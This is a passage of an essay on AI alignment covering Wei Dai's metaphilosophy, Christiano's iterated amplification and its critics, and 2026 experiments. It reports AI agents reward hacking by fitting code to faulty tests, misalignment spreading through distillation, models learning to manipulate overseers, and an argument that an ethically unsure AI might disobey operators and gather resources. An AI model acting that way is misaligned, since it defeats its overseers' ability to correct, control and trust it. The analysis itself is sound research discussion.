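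Another option is black-box metaphilosophical AI, which relies on the minds of human philosophers without requiring its builders to understand how those minds work. Dai's general objection is that it is hard to test or repair something you don't understand. He also had a more specific objection to indirect normativity, Christiano's 2012 proposal to rely on the judgment of a person thinking in a safe simulated environment. The system would need enormous power before it could find out what the person concluded. Nobody could safely test it at that stage, and it wasn't clear why it would behave well in the meantime.

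The last option is white-box metaphilosophical AI, in which people understand philosophy well enough to write it as an algorithm. Dai thought this might be the most promising option, mainly because too few people had tried it to provide strong evidence that it was beyond human ability. However, there was no visible progress. He concluded that people probably couldn't solve the necessary problems with much confidence until they became significantly smarter, for instance through genetic selection.

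Iterated amplification is a black-box design, because it relies on a person's judgment and nobody has to specify what makes that judgment good. It avoids one of the 2013 objections because the overseer is involved from the first round, so the system doesn't have to become very powerful before it can consult anyone. But Dai thought Christiano's newer ideas were worse in another way. An overseer might have to deal with manipulative messages from superintelligent AI systems under time pressure, while the person in the simulation would at least have had a safe place to think. Dai used the phrase "metaphilosophical paternalism" for the question of how much protection and correction people need before anyone can expect them to work out what they really value. He thought they needed a lot, and that providing it would be harder than either Christiano or MIRI believed.

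Christiano objected to the taxonomy itself in a comment on the 2013 post. He thought it might suit a single system designed to run the whole future, but he saw no strong argument that people had to design such a system with knowledge close to what they had then. The best argument he knew was that AI might go very suddenly from roughly human ability to world domination, which he gave a probability of less than 10%. Without such a jump, he thought, people could stay in control of their AI systems and use them to become better prepared.

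He also thought the list was incomplete, because a system could act on a model of what its user would want. People can check whether this model is sensible while the system is still fairly weak. The model also doesn't need to include answers to every question about the universe in advance, because the user would want time to think.

Dai replied that an AI system like this would leave him no better off philosophically. He would ask it for a chance to reflect, which he already had. Meanwhile, less reflective people would use their own systems to develop dangerous technology, and he would have to do the same to keep up. Christiano pointed out that people would face this kind of competition even without AI, and that human societies have become better at coordinating over time. Dai thought they were still very bad at it, since they hadn't even managed nuclear disarmament.

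Christiano was right about testing. Developers have had years to study a series of gradually stronger models, which answers the objection that a black box can't be tested before it is dangerous. But people can only test for mistakes they would recognise, so Dai's more general objection still applies to philosophy.

### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Dai gave a more general version of the argument in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. Starting from the premise that a good long-term future depends on right answers to hard philosophical questions, he lists every way he knows of that the development of AI could still lead to them. The first three are close to the designs from 2013:

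1. People solve the important problems and program in the solutions.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
3. AI systems learn philosophical reasoning from people, or use simulations of people.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress before space colonisation, and people spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with help from AI.
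5. AI systems are corrigible to their users. Enough users care about philosophy to make the future mostly good, and their AI systems keep them safe and secure their share of resources until they have answers.

The last premise is that each of these will probably go wrong somewhere, because people are easily misled, compete with one another and struggle to coordinate. Dai concludes that a good outcome is harder to achieve than it looks.

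One commenter called this an argument from lack of imagination, since it depends on the list being complete. Dai answered that he had never said it was complete, and that other people's additions had already made him slightly more optimistic. But he argued that if people search for a long time and every plausible approach they find looks difficult, that is some evidence that the problem is difficult.

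The commenter agreed, but gave an example from physics in which a foundational problem turned out not to matter much. Soviet physicists rejected a whole approach to particle physics for years because of a theoretical difficulty called the Landau pole. Quantum electrodynamics has this difficulty and is still mathematically inconsistent, yet it is the most precise theory in physics. People might likewise make adequate progress on AI without settling the philosophy. The difference is that the physicists could tell from experiments that their theory was working.

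The argument also depends on how the risks in the five scenarios are related. Suppose each has only a 20% chance of working. If the chances are independent and the world can try all five, at least one works with probability

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

So five difficult routes could add up to fairly good odds, but if they all fail for the same reason, the odds stay close to 20%. Dai's view implies that they share a major cause of failure, which is that people can't reliably tell good philosophy from bad. Only the second scenario would remove that cause, which is the best reason to give it special attention.

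Iterated amplification belongs mostly to the fifth scenario. Rohin Shah was most optimistic about this scenario, which he thought might "just work" if enough overseers cared about getting the questions right. Dai doubted that caring was enough. A corrigible system has to ask its users about whatever it is unsure of, and in a fast-changing world some of those questions could distort the users' values. Other people's AI systems might also try to distort them. Shah answered that overseers who worried about this could tell their systems to be careful, and that a system could hold back risky questions until it had helped people develop a theory of which ones were harmful.

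But to develop such a theory, people would have to distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Dai thought an AI system could do this if people had solved metaphilosophy. He also suggested having the system consult idealised versions of its users, so that it could undo the damage afterwards.

### Why philosophical questions stay open

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai relates philosophy to a well-known weakness of machine learning. When an input is very unlike its training data, a model often gives a confident answer that is more or less random. People, however, sometimes notice that a question is strange, such as whether insects matter morally, and feel confused. They then reason about it and may reach an answer they have some reason to believe.

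A commenter suggested that a statistical learner could be confused in the same sense. If a coin lands heads a thousand times, the learner becomes almost certain that it always will. A single tail then spreads the learner's belief over more possibilities, and the learner should start exploring again. This fairly describes confusion about coins, where the learner already has a list of things the coin might do. With insects, people don't know what the possibilities are or what would count as evidence for them.

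Philosophy may be able to deal with any kind of problem, but it is extremely slow. Dai thinks this is why people have benefited most from using it to find faster methods. They used it to work out how science should proceed instead of answering each scientific question philosophically, and they did something similar for mathematics with logic. He suggests using philosophy to find faster methods for philosophy too.

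A philosophical argument, unlike a proof, has no agreed set of permitted steps, so an objection that nobody has thought of yet could overturn any part of it, and a further objection could overturn the first. A commenter gave the example of the view that knowledge is justified true belief, which lasted about 2,300 years before Edmund Gettier published counterexamples. This lack of a fixed last round matters for schemes in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, because the debate may end before anyone raises an objection that would change the verdict. If philosophy always works like this, a tree of human helpers that stops after a fixed number of levels could miss such an objection too.

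The self-revising computer that Dai compares to philosophy is a theoretical machine that Jürgen Schmidhuber described. It solves a problem if it eventually stops changing its answer and the last answer is correct. Suppose it has to determine whether a program ever finishes running. It writes "no" immediately and starts the program. If the program finishes, the machine changes its answer to "yes". Its final answer is always correct, even though Alan Turing proved that no ordinary computer can answer this question for every program. But someone who looks at the machine after a billion steps and sees "no" can't tell whether that is the final answer.

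If a machine like this is people's only means of answering important questions, they could try to understand it, which for philosophy means solving metaphilosophy. They could also protect it and let it run, for example by halting technological progress while people think, or they could train a model to imitate it.

A serious problem with imitation is that a model can match its training data perfectly and still be wrong. If a developer trains a model on the machine's answers after a billion steps, the model will learn to answer "no" for every program that takes longer than that, including those that eventually finish. A model trained on philosophy as it stands in 2026 might make the same kind of mistake. Dai adds that people can observe only part of how philosophy works, because much of it happens in philosophers' heads.

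### Proposing, judging and changing one's mind

To explain what training might miss, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts. Philosophers propose ideas, arguments and objections, and they judge existing ones. Their reading and thinking also gradually change a hidden state of mind, which affects what they later propose and how they judge it.

Judging looks easiest to learn, because people can rate arguments and a model can learn to predict the ratings. A computer could then search for the arguments that the learned judge rates highest, skipping the other two parts. Dai allows that this could work well, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that it wouldn't end in disaster, especially in the long run, without understanding what the missing parts contribute.

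A simple calculation shows why the way people propose ideas might matter. Suppose one candidate argument in a hundred is a bad one that the learned judge rates above every good one. Someone who asks the judge about a single argument has a 1% chance of meeting such a mistake. A search through 500 candidates will include at least one with probability

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

and will then choose it. Human philosophers have imperfect judgment too, but they consider far fewer arguments, and they don't pick them by searching for whatever will impress them most. A stronger search makes the problem worse.

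The hidden state matters because standards of judgment change. If someone had trained a judge on philosophy written before 1600, it would probably have rated arguments about slavery much as people did then. A search could have found arguments that better met those standards, but it wouldn't have changed the standards. People did change theirs, but their books mostly record the views they ended up with and contain little about how they came to them.

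Dai thought it would be very hard or impossible for machine learning to capture the other two parts, because there were too few examples of people having new philosophical ideas and nobody could observe the hidden state. His claim about proposing ideas looks weaker now that language models easily produce philosophical arguments. Shah had suggested in 2019 that philosophy might be relatively easy to automate because there is so much of it on the internet. Dai answered that science has far more text and its claims can be tested by experiment, so developers can train models much harder on it before anything goes wrong. His claim about the hidden state has held up better. A model changes during training, but its developers choose what to reward, so they would need to know which changes are improvements.

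Some optimists hope to improve how AI systems' philosophical answers are judged by testing the systems on questions whose answers people feel sure of but nobody can verify. In a discussion on the site of the research organisation Forethought, one participant objected that this doesn't settle how people should decide which answers are right. An AI system's basic standards of reasoning also have to be plausible in themselves, and matching labelled examples doesn't show that they are. So even a plan that relies on training needs some metaphilosophy to produce the training data.

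Dai concedes that AI systems might learn philosophy anyway. He told Shah that people developed the ability "for some mysterious reason that we don't understand", and AI systems might develop it for the same reason. But he thinks relying on this would be risky. People may not find out that AI systems have failed to learn philosophy until they already have human-level AI. Even if the systems seem to have learned it, people won't know whether the systems are helping or misleading them.

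### Checking models against one another

The most practical reply to Dai came from a commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, who doubted that anyone would ever know they had "solved" metaphilosophy. The commenter suggested that people instead build a series of better and better models of philosophical reasoning. They would compare each model's conclusions with human reasoning it hadn't seen in training, with the other models' conclusions, and with those of groups of people set up to think without outside pressure.

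If the models kept agreeing with one another and with the protected groups as they improved, people would have a reason to trust them and could then take an action that most of the models approved of. The commenter thought it would be enough for each model to find the others' answers acceptable and not disastrous, and didn't expect the answers to be identical.

This standard is sensible because it is much weaker than requiring the truth. It could also catch many of the errors in the three-part model. For example, if a frozen judge began to reward bad arguments, its conclusions would probably diverge from those of people who were still thinking.

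Dai agreed that it could lead to a good outcome but considered it much riskier than either understanding philosophy or protecting the people who do it. He thought people could easily miss an error because they didn't know to test for it. Every model might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that people may not have discovered yet. For example, no test would have included a question about minds that can be copied before anyone had thought about them. The models could agree on every question people thought to ask and still all get the new ones wrong.

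The protected groups might eventually discover the missing questions, but that could take decades or centuries. A check that slow is close to Dai's own alternative of letting people think for as long as they need. He didn't expect such a group to be especially hard to arrange. He imagined leading philosophers and AI researchers in a safe place, with good rules for working together and no deadline.

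Agreement may also be the wrong thing to look for. A Forethought podcast discusses a later version of the idea, in which developers give AI systems different rules of reasoning and see where they converge. It raises the worry that people will weed out any system whose moral conclusions seem weird, and so lock in something mediocre. In 1600, that filter might have removed the systems that objected to slavery.

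### Uncertainty about the nature of values

Until recently, Dai hoped that developers could build AI systems that were both aligned and good at philosophy. In late 2025, he argued that the two goals conflict, because a system can't be certain that it should do what people want if it takes either of two possibilities seriously. One is that there are objective moral facts. The other is that an agent's real values are whatever it would hold after long reflection, in which case an AI system's real values might differ from any person's.

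Training could distort a system's beliefs. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an operator tells a system to start a huge insect farm. The system sees a 5% chance that this violates an objective moral fact, and considers such a violation 100 times as bad as wrongly disobeying. The expected loss from obeying is 0.05 × 100 = 5, and the expected loss from disobeying is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so the system disobeys. It will obey only if it puts the chance of a violation below 1 in 101, or about 1%. Training that rewards obedience therefore pushes the system to lower its estimate of that chance, regardless of the arguments about insects.

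The system might instead profess uncertainty about ethics in general but never apply it to its own values, which would probably distort its conclusions about the values of AI systems. This is especially awkward if people want to use such systems for alignment research, which requires thinking clearly about those values.

Dai thinks that a wise person who is unsure about morality should avoid moral catastrophes and gather generally useful resources until they know more. By the same reasoning, a wise AI system should gather resources for itself.

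This argument works only if the system's philosophical beliefs affect what it does, as Dai acknowledges. Even then, someone can accept a role without being certain that it is justified. A judge may doubt that a law is fair and still apply it, partly because society would be worse if judges followed their own theories. Similarly, a system that is unsure about ethics should also doubt its own judgment, which is a reason to let people correct it. Whether this reason outweighs a 5% chance of a moral disaster depends on the numbers, so Dai's conflict is real. But the conflict shows only that complete commitment to human wishes is hard to justify philosophically, and a system could be safe with a weaker commitment.

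In another late 2025 argument, Dai warned developers not to base a design on their own preferred theory of metaethics, the study of what moral values are. Experts in cryptography, the field in which he first became known, similarly tell engineers not to invent their own ciphers, because an inventor's failure to find a flaw is very weak evidence that there isn't one.

The theories call for different designs, and the choice isn't only between accepting and denying objective moral facts. Non-cognitivism holds that moral statements express attitudes rather than describe facts. Dai takes it to imply that people can't be wrong about their values and don't need help thinking about them. If people can be wrong about their values, a system built on the assumption that they can't would leave their moral errors uncorrected.

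He thinks many alignment researchers assume this without noticing, because their designs include nothing to help people examine their values. Christiano's answer to the 2013 taxonomy is a partial defence, since protecting a user's time to reflect doesn't require assuming that the user is already right. But developers have to treat some things as settled in any design, including who gets to reflect and what counts as interference. They can reduce their dependence on one theory but probably can't remove it.

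### Is there a correct method to find?

Dai's programme assumes that there is a correct way to do philosophy. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* doubted this, suggesting that there may be none, just as there may be no correct preferences, and that people may simply be making things up based on their background and surroundings. The commenter also thought people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they keep testing their reasoning against reality. On this view, someone who wants to get better at philosophy might learn more by starting a company than by thinking alone.

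Dai accepted that there might be no correct method, and wished more people would study that possibility. He was less convinced by the advice about companies, and asked which philosophical questions anyone had answered that way. The commenter replied that building things and arguing with people had made them less confused about their own values and decisions. That is believable, but it doesn't help much with questions about insects or one-in-a-trillion gambles, where we get no feedback from reality.

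Another reader pointed out that if philosophy has no correct method, people have even more reason to think about it before they hand it to AI. They can delegate a question that has a right answer to anyone who can find it. But if the answer depends on which ways of reasoning people endorse, they have to decide that for themselves before systems smarter than they are take over the work. The sceptic thought this was reasonable. It would change Dai's project, though, because a white-box theory would then describe a choice people had made, and another society could choose differently without being mistaken.

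The philosopher Timothy Williamson's position leads to a different objection. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) explains that he regards philosophy as a science, though, like mathematics and computer science, not a natural one. If so, AI systems that learn to do other sciences well might learn philosophy in much the same way, without anyone needing a special theory of it first. However, the comparison with mathematics is less encouraging than it sounds, because Williamson's view doesn't supply anything like a proof assistant for ethics.

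Even people who think there is a method may doubt that anyone can find it directly. One commenter on Dai's 2019 post argued that automating a skill is usually harder than exercising it. For example, people could walk long before they could program a robot to walk. The commenter concluded that philosophers would probably have to solve many ordinary problems first, notice what their solutions had in common, and build a general method from that. Dai replied that people can already do philosophy, though slowly, and that a general method can be easier to find than the answer to a particular question. For example, someone might program an AI system with a good theory of decisions and let it solve a problem they don't understand themselves.

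Engineers have since trained robots to walk without writing down how walking works. This seems to favour the optimists, although the trainers can see when a robot walks badly because it falls over.

Dai has never been confident that his approach will succeed. In 2019 he said it had a small chance of a high return, and that he didn't expect anyone to solve metaphilosophy before the first human-level AI. He thought it was worth trying partly because failure would be evidence that the problem is hard, which might help persuade people to accept sacrifices such as slowing technology down. By 2023 he was making little progress alone and had found almost nobody else working on it. Of four people he had spoken to in AI safety, one was sure they had a solution but was too busy to publish it. Another expected the first advanced AI to create digital copies of human minds, which could then do the philosophy.

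Interest has grown a little since then. In June 2026, Forethought interviewed Dai on whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI with questions about the long-run future. They also discussed whether good institutions might be enough even if philosophers never agree. Relying on institutions would suit the sceptics, because institutions can let people with different methods live together without deciding which method is correct. But somebody would still have to decide whether insects, or the AI systems themselves, get a say in those institutions.

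## Does alignment survive repeated rounds of training?

By the thirtieth round of iterated amplification, a model could be imitating the work of more than a billion people, and nobody could check it without help. Christiano argues by induction that such a model can still be trusted. People can make the first model safe because it is weak. If a person working with copies of one safe model can always train a slightly stronger model that is also safe, then every model in the series is safe, however capable.

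Yudkowsky thinks that a large enough black box will eventually kill the people who rely on it. In a 2017 exchange, Christiano agreed that this would happen to people who faced an arbitrarily large one. But he argued that before anyone tries to build an aligned AI system with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199, so the overseer is never far behind the model it trains.

This is a good answer to the worry that overseers will be hopelessly outmatched. But small errors can still build up over many rounds of training, so the overseer also has to find and correct them.

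### What the induction requires

In the comments on Zhu's FAQ, Christiano discussed guaranteeing that each model performs well on average and never works against its overseers' control. A commenter argued that the induction needs a third guarantee, that the overseeing team can tell when a new model works against the team's control. A team could do well on average by detecting this fault in almost every model it might examine, but still miss it in the one it is actually training.

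Christiano replied that about half of the team's work would be repeatedly checking the current model, so a team that kept failing at this wouldn't be performing well on average. If each check has a 90% chance of finding an input that makes a faulty model misbehave, three independent checks would all miss the fault only once in 1,000 times. A team that is only good on average could therefore provide a guarantee about the model's worst behaviour.

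The commenter pointed out that the checks may not be independent. Christiano was relying on results from online learning, a branch of machine learning theory. These results limit how many mistakes a model makes over a long sequence of tasks, but not when it makes them. If the limit still allows 1,000 mistakes, the next 1,000 checks could all fail. Christiano accepted this and said a guarantee would then take 1,001 checks.

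Christiano thought the harder problem was designing a check the team could do. Asking the team to find an input that causes bad behaviour wouldn't work, and he considered finding a better task an important research goal. If nobody could train a model that people could certify as safe, he wrote, "we are just screwed anyway". So the induction works if the team can recognise the faults that matter, and his critics mostly doubt that it can.

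### Yudkowsky's objections

In 2018, Yudkowsky published a long list of objections to the method, with Christiano's replies inserted. Overall, he complained that he couldn't find any version of the method that worked as a whole, because Christiano's answer to one difficulty always seemed to make another worse.

Yudkowsky's first objection was that a group of aligned workers may not itself be aligned. He borrowed an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating symbols. The room as a whole can hold a conversation in Chinese, but the person inside can't use it to order the food they like. Similarly, if good people each carry out one small step of a computation they don't understand, their goodness has no effect on what the computation does.

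Christiano agreed that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole. But he thought misalignment had specific causes, namely processes that search hard for ways to achieve something people don't want. His plan was to start with weak agents that don't do this and combine them in ways that add ability without adding such a search. He conceded that a group of aligned agents could still carry out a dangerous search, which would leave the original problem unsolved. He thought his main disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far people can divide up hard thinking, and he hoped experiments would settle it.

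Yudkowsky very much liked one part of the proposal: an exact imitation of a trustworthy person is exactly as trustworthy as the person. This avoids a common problem with training. A developer can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to test that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send out mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of someone who would never secretly send such signals won't send them either.

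How quickly this protection disappears depends on how the imitation falls short. Yudkowsky would mostly trust a copy of Christiano that differed only in having an IQ five points lower. But if we know only that people can't tell the copy from a human, it could differ from Christiano in any way people can't detect.

Imitating a person exactly is also harder than outperforming them. Playing Go so much like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku that scholars couldn't tell the difference would take more skill than beating him. Yudkowsky concluded that a system able to imitate people this closely would already be extremely powerful. Developers would have to rely on that system before the method had produced anything trustworthy.

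Christiano replied that he had never planned to rely on perfect imitation. He wanted imperfect imitators that would "mess up all over the place" without trying to subvert anyone, so that becoming less intelligent wouldn't make them less aligned. To catch hidden transmitters, he relied on a stronger overseer with insight into the model's thinking, and on searches for the inputs most likely to make the model misbehave. He said that if Yudkowsky convinced him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

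They also disagreed about cost. In an earlier discussion, Christiano had suggested training a million different predictors of human behaviour, in the hope that at least one would be honest, and using real people's behaviour to expose the others. Yudkowsky estimated that a dishonest predictor might need to move only a millionth of its probability onto false messages. Each comparison with a real person would then count against it very slightly, and after seven million comparisons its standing relative to an honest predictor would have fallen by a factor of

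(1 − 10⁻⁶)^7,000,000 ≈ 1/1,100

Sorting through a million predictors would take an estimated 14 million comparisons. If each one takes a person a day, that is more than 38,000 years of work. Christiano thought better mathematics could reduce this to a few comparisons for each bad predictor, but by then he had become pessimistic about the idea for other reasons. He was also stricter than Yudkowsky about how much a method could slow AI down. He thought a method that made AI even ten times slower was almost totally doomed, while Yudkowsky would have considered one that made it twenty times slower.

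Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme couldn't produce a powerful aligned AI system unless people already had an aligned superintelligence. Christiano accepted that most of the difficulties were real, but thought they would affect other approaches too, including MIRI's, and that working on agent foundations put off dealing with them.

### Squiggles and safety margins

When Zhu's FAQ appeared, Yudkowsky commented that he thought his disagreement with Christiano was mainly about what training produces. He thought Christiano often reasoned as if training a model to do X produced a model that did X, while he expected a model that mostly did X but had "weird squiggles". For example, an image classifier may label nearly every photograph correctly but can fail when someone changes a picture in a way people would hardly notice. Ordinary use may rarely reveal such faults, but a powerful system searching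 for unusual plans could run into them. Yudkowsky also expected a flawed model to train its successor poorly.

Yudkowsky thought corrigibility would be especially hard to learn from examples, because deferring to people would be unnatural for a powerful mind. He compared it to believing that 51 (3 × 17) is a prime number. A superintelligence might sincerely hold this belief and keep it while becoming better at everything else. But training on people's guesses about how such a system would behave would be unlikely to produce one, because almost everything else it learned would conflict with the belief.

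Christiano answered that a model has to avoid catastrophic failures, which people can't recover from, but doesn't have to match people's wishes exactly. It can keep well away from anything that might cause a catastrophe, and people can correct its other mistakes by training it further on the situations in which it made them. Another commenter doubted that anyone could separate the two kinds of failure so neatly. If an AI system is helping to prevent a nuclear war, the commenter argued, avoiding catastrophe is part of every decision it makes, and many small decisions could go wrong together.

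Christiano's answer is strong for acts like killing people or disabling an off switch, because a model needs only a rough idea of these acts to avoid them by a wide margin. It is weaker for philosophy. If each model in a series gave insects slightly less moral weight than the one before, no single change would look like a catastrophe, and nobody would know where to set the safety margin.

### How capable must the first model be?

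The induction also needs a safe starting point. In the 2017 exchange, Buck Shlegeris, who later worked with Christiano on the method's first experiments, guessed that Yudkowsky would respond to the IQ argument by saying that an aligned system with an IQ of 199 would be very useful, but people probably wouldn't have one. On this view, even if the first model in the series were quite stupid, the learning process that produced it would have to be powerful, perhaps powerful enough to create systems with aims of their own. And without a lot of coordination, somebody else would build the IQ-200 system directly.

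Christiano replied that the first model would be less capable than a person and similar to AI systems that already existed. He said that anyone who thought the plan failed at this stage should be able to say what such systems couldn't do. Shlegeris, still guessing at Yudkowsky's view, said that these systems wouldn't help much with amplification until developers added things like memory and planning, and that the dangerous aims would appear at the same time.

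AI agents now plan, use tools and build on one another's work, so existing systems can take part in something like amplification. Christiano was right that useful assistants would come well before anything that could easily overpower people. These assistants could still have hidden aims, but developers can at least study them, which Yudkowsky's argument seemed to rule out.

### Aligned for which tasks?

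Stuart Armstrong argued in another critique that "preserving alignment" isn't well defined, because an AI system is aligned only for certain tasks and at a certain level of power. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. Armstrong accepted that some process could probably produce a next model that was also safe when given the same tasks and options as the current one. But the method needs the next model to be safe on harder tasks with more options, and he considered this a completely different question.

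Armstrong also described how manipulation could develop without anyone intending it. If a person asks several copies of a model for a plan and stops as soon as one produces a plan the person likes, the next model learns to get approval quickly. After a few more rounds, he thought, the models could be extremely good at manipulating the person, who would be relying on those same models to detect the problem. Looking for corrupted models might make things worse by favouring the ones best at appearing honest.

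The people involved could also cause alignment to fail. Someone overseeing an early round might not trust the overseers of later rounds, and might use the current models to find ways of steering those overseers. Even if that person had good motives, the next model would still learn to manipulate people.

Armstrong thought developers could easily patch these particular faults, but he worried about relying on patches until nobody could find any more holes. One commenter replied that he had left out corrigibility, which is supposed to make the models correct such errors themselves. Another pointed out that people could inspect the work, because the method divides it into tasks they can understand. Both replies have some merit, but they assume that the overseer can still recognise manipulation after several rounds of it. Armstrong would have been more sympathetic to a modest version of the plan,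 in which people stop after perhaps ten rounds and use the result to help solve the remaining problems.

### Traits hidden in training data

Nobody has run the whole scheme on powerful models, but some recent experiments test processes that resemble parts of it, such as distillation. In 2025, researchers discovered what they called subliminal learning, in which a student model can acquire a trait from a teacher model through data that seems unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment, in which the researchers told a teacher to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A student trained on these numbers also came to prefer owls.

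Blank and colleagues found that instructing the teacher to love owls shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student that started as the same model learns a similar shift when it is trained to reproduce those numbers. Different models represent concepts differently, which explains why this transfer mostly fails when the teacher and student started as different models.

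More worrying traits can also spread this way. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to give harmful answers on narrow subjects such as medical advice. In one set of tests on a Llama model, the teachers gave coherent but harmful answers 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. The researchers then trained student models on the teachers' answers to other questions, after removing any answers that looked harmful. The students gave harmful answers 57.6% of the time.

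In another version, the students wrote their own answers and the teacher only scored them word by word. This is closer to Christiano's idea of distillation by reward, and it raised the rate to 67.2%, but the rate was only 24.5% when the training questions were mathematics problems. With a different model, removing harmful answers the student wrote during training did not change the result.

So an overseer can pass on a hidden flaw even if every answer in the training data looks fine to people who read it. But Askin and colleagues also found that aligned teachers could bring misaligned students back to nearly their original level of safety. This is encouraging for the induction, which requires that good overseers produce good models. But the students may have recovered so easily because they had extensive safety training before the researchers misaligned them.

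The effect may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that animal preferences spread only with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model instead of all its weights. In one case, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when given none. The original figure was 8.9%. Askin and colleagues used LoRA too, so it isn't clear how much misalignment would pass through full-scale training. The teacher in Christiano's scheme is a team led by a person, which might weaken the effect further.

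### What happens over many rounds

Those experiments involved one teacher and one student. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, repeated the process. They took models that refused harmful requests, gave each one a harmless cue, such as the word "Excellent", and trained it to respond without the cue as it would have with it. The updated model then became the teacher for the next step.

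The training used 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models refused or answered safely. In a separate safety test, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters complied with 31% of the requests before the training and 97% after it. A Phi model went from 26% to 94%. The models' performance on mathematics stayed intact. Praise from a simulated user also made the models less safe, even though the user approved of the model's refusals, but the cue "Do not help with my request" did not. In tests of one family of models, safety deteriorated more in the larger ones.

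Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes the first few words of an answer and that repetition amplifies the change. If so, the first teacher looks harmless and each model differs very little from its teacher, but the later models behave in ways nobody intended.

However, this was the kind of repeated copying that Zhu's FAQ warned against, in which no person or stronger team examines each new model. An overseer could have caught this failure with an ordinary safety test. The reported figures come from the stage of training with the highest combined misalignment scores and exclude models that had begun to produce nonsense.

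*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reported much less alarming results. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, including flattery and general misalignment, and then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. In their main experiments, the traits usually stayed about the same or faded. When the models learned from free-form documents, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs. Small changes could reverse the outcome. A superstitious optimism grew stronger when the researchers started with 24 examples of it, but faded almost completely when they started with 26.

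Traits grew reliably when Roe and colleagues kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers to those of the original. The growth mostly disappeared when they restarted each round from the original model. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had also kept training the same model. Developers using Christiano's method would therefore be wise to start each round from a fixed original, even though continuous training is more efficient. But training also has to pass on corrigibility, which could fade in the same way. None of these experiments tested whether corrigibility would last.

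### Whether good agents stay good in groups

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides evidence about amplification. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 AI agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer. An agent could pass only by writing code to fit the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the problem.

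Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. After reading that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated without seeing anyone else's work.

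This supports Yudkowsky and Armstrong on an important point, because testing one copy of a model doesn't show how a group of copies will behave. A good overseer wasn't enough either. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record cheated anyway.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents after Vaid planted a single cheater. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating if they came early enough. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two warnings. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

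But groups don't corrupt every model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This suggests developers can train agents to resist bad examples. The habit of cheating also weakened outside the original conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. On the second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

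Vaid didn't train any models on the groups' work, so the experiments don't show that a later model would inherit the cheating. But in iterated amplification, any cheats that the person in charge accepted would become examples for the next model to copy. The honest agents in the experiments could also tell that the test was wrong, but if a team of agents adopted a bad argument about insects, there might be nobody on the team who knew enough to give a warning.

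How much of this applies to Christiano's scheme depends on what the workers can see. Vaid's teams resemble strong HCH, which has shared memory. In weak HCH, a worker wouldn't normally see how its teammates had handled the same problem. This should make it harder for bad habits to spread, but workers also wouldn't see one another's warnings, and each would have only a small part of the problem to reason about.

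## Can hard thinking be divided into small steps?

A worker who sees only a small part of a problem can still help to solve it, as long as somebody has divided the problem well. Researchers call this factored cognition. Christiano's method depends on it, because each new model learns from a team whose members are each weaker than the team as a whole. HCH, the idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves, sets the limit on what the method could achieve.

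### The universality claim

Christiano hopes that a large enough tree could reach any conclusion a great thinker could. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* argues that all difficult insights come from chains of smaller and easier ones, so anyone who can take the small steps can reach those insights given enough time. Christiano thinks that most people above some threshold of intelligence are "universal" in this sense, and that chimpanzees aren't.

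Zhu's example is a person with an IQ of 120 who knows only arithmetic and has to prove Fermat's last theorem. This is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. Zhu supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 could do it alone in 2,000 years, since people with lower IQs than that made most of the progress in mathematics. He also supposes that someone with an IQ of 160 would need 100 years to make the progress that the first person makes in one, and that the same ratio holds between 140 and 160 and between 120 and 140. The person with an IQ of 120 therefore needs

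2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years

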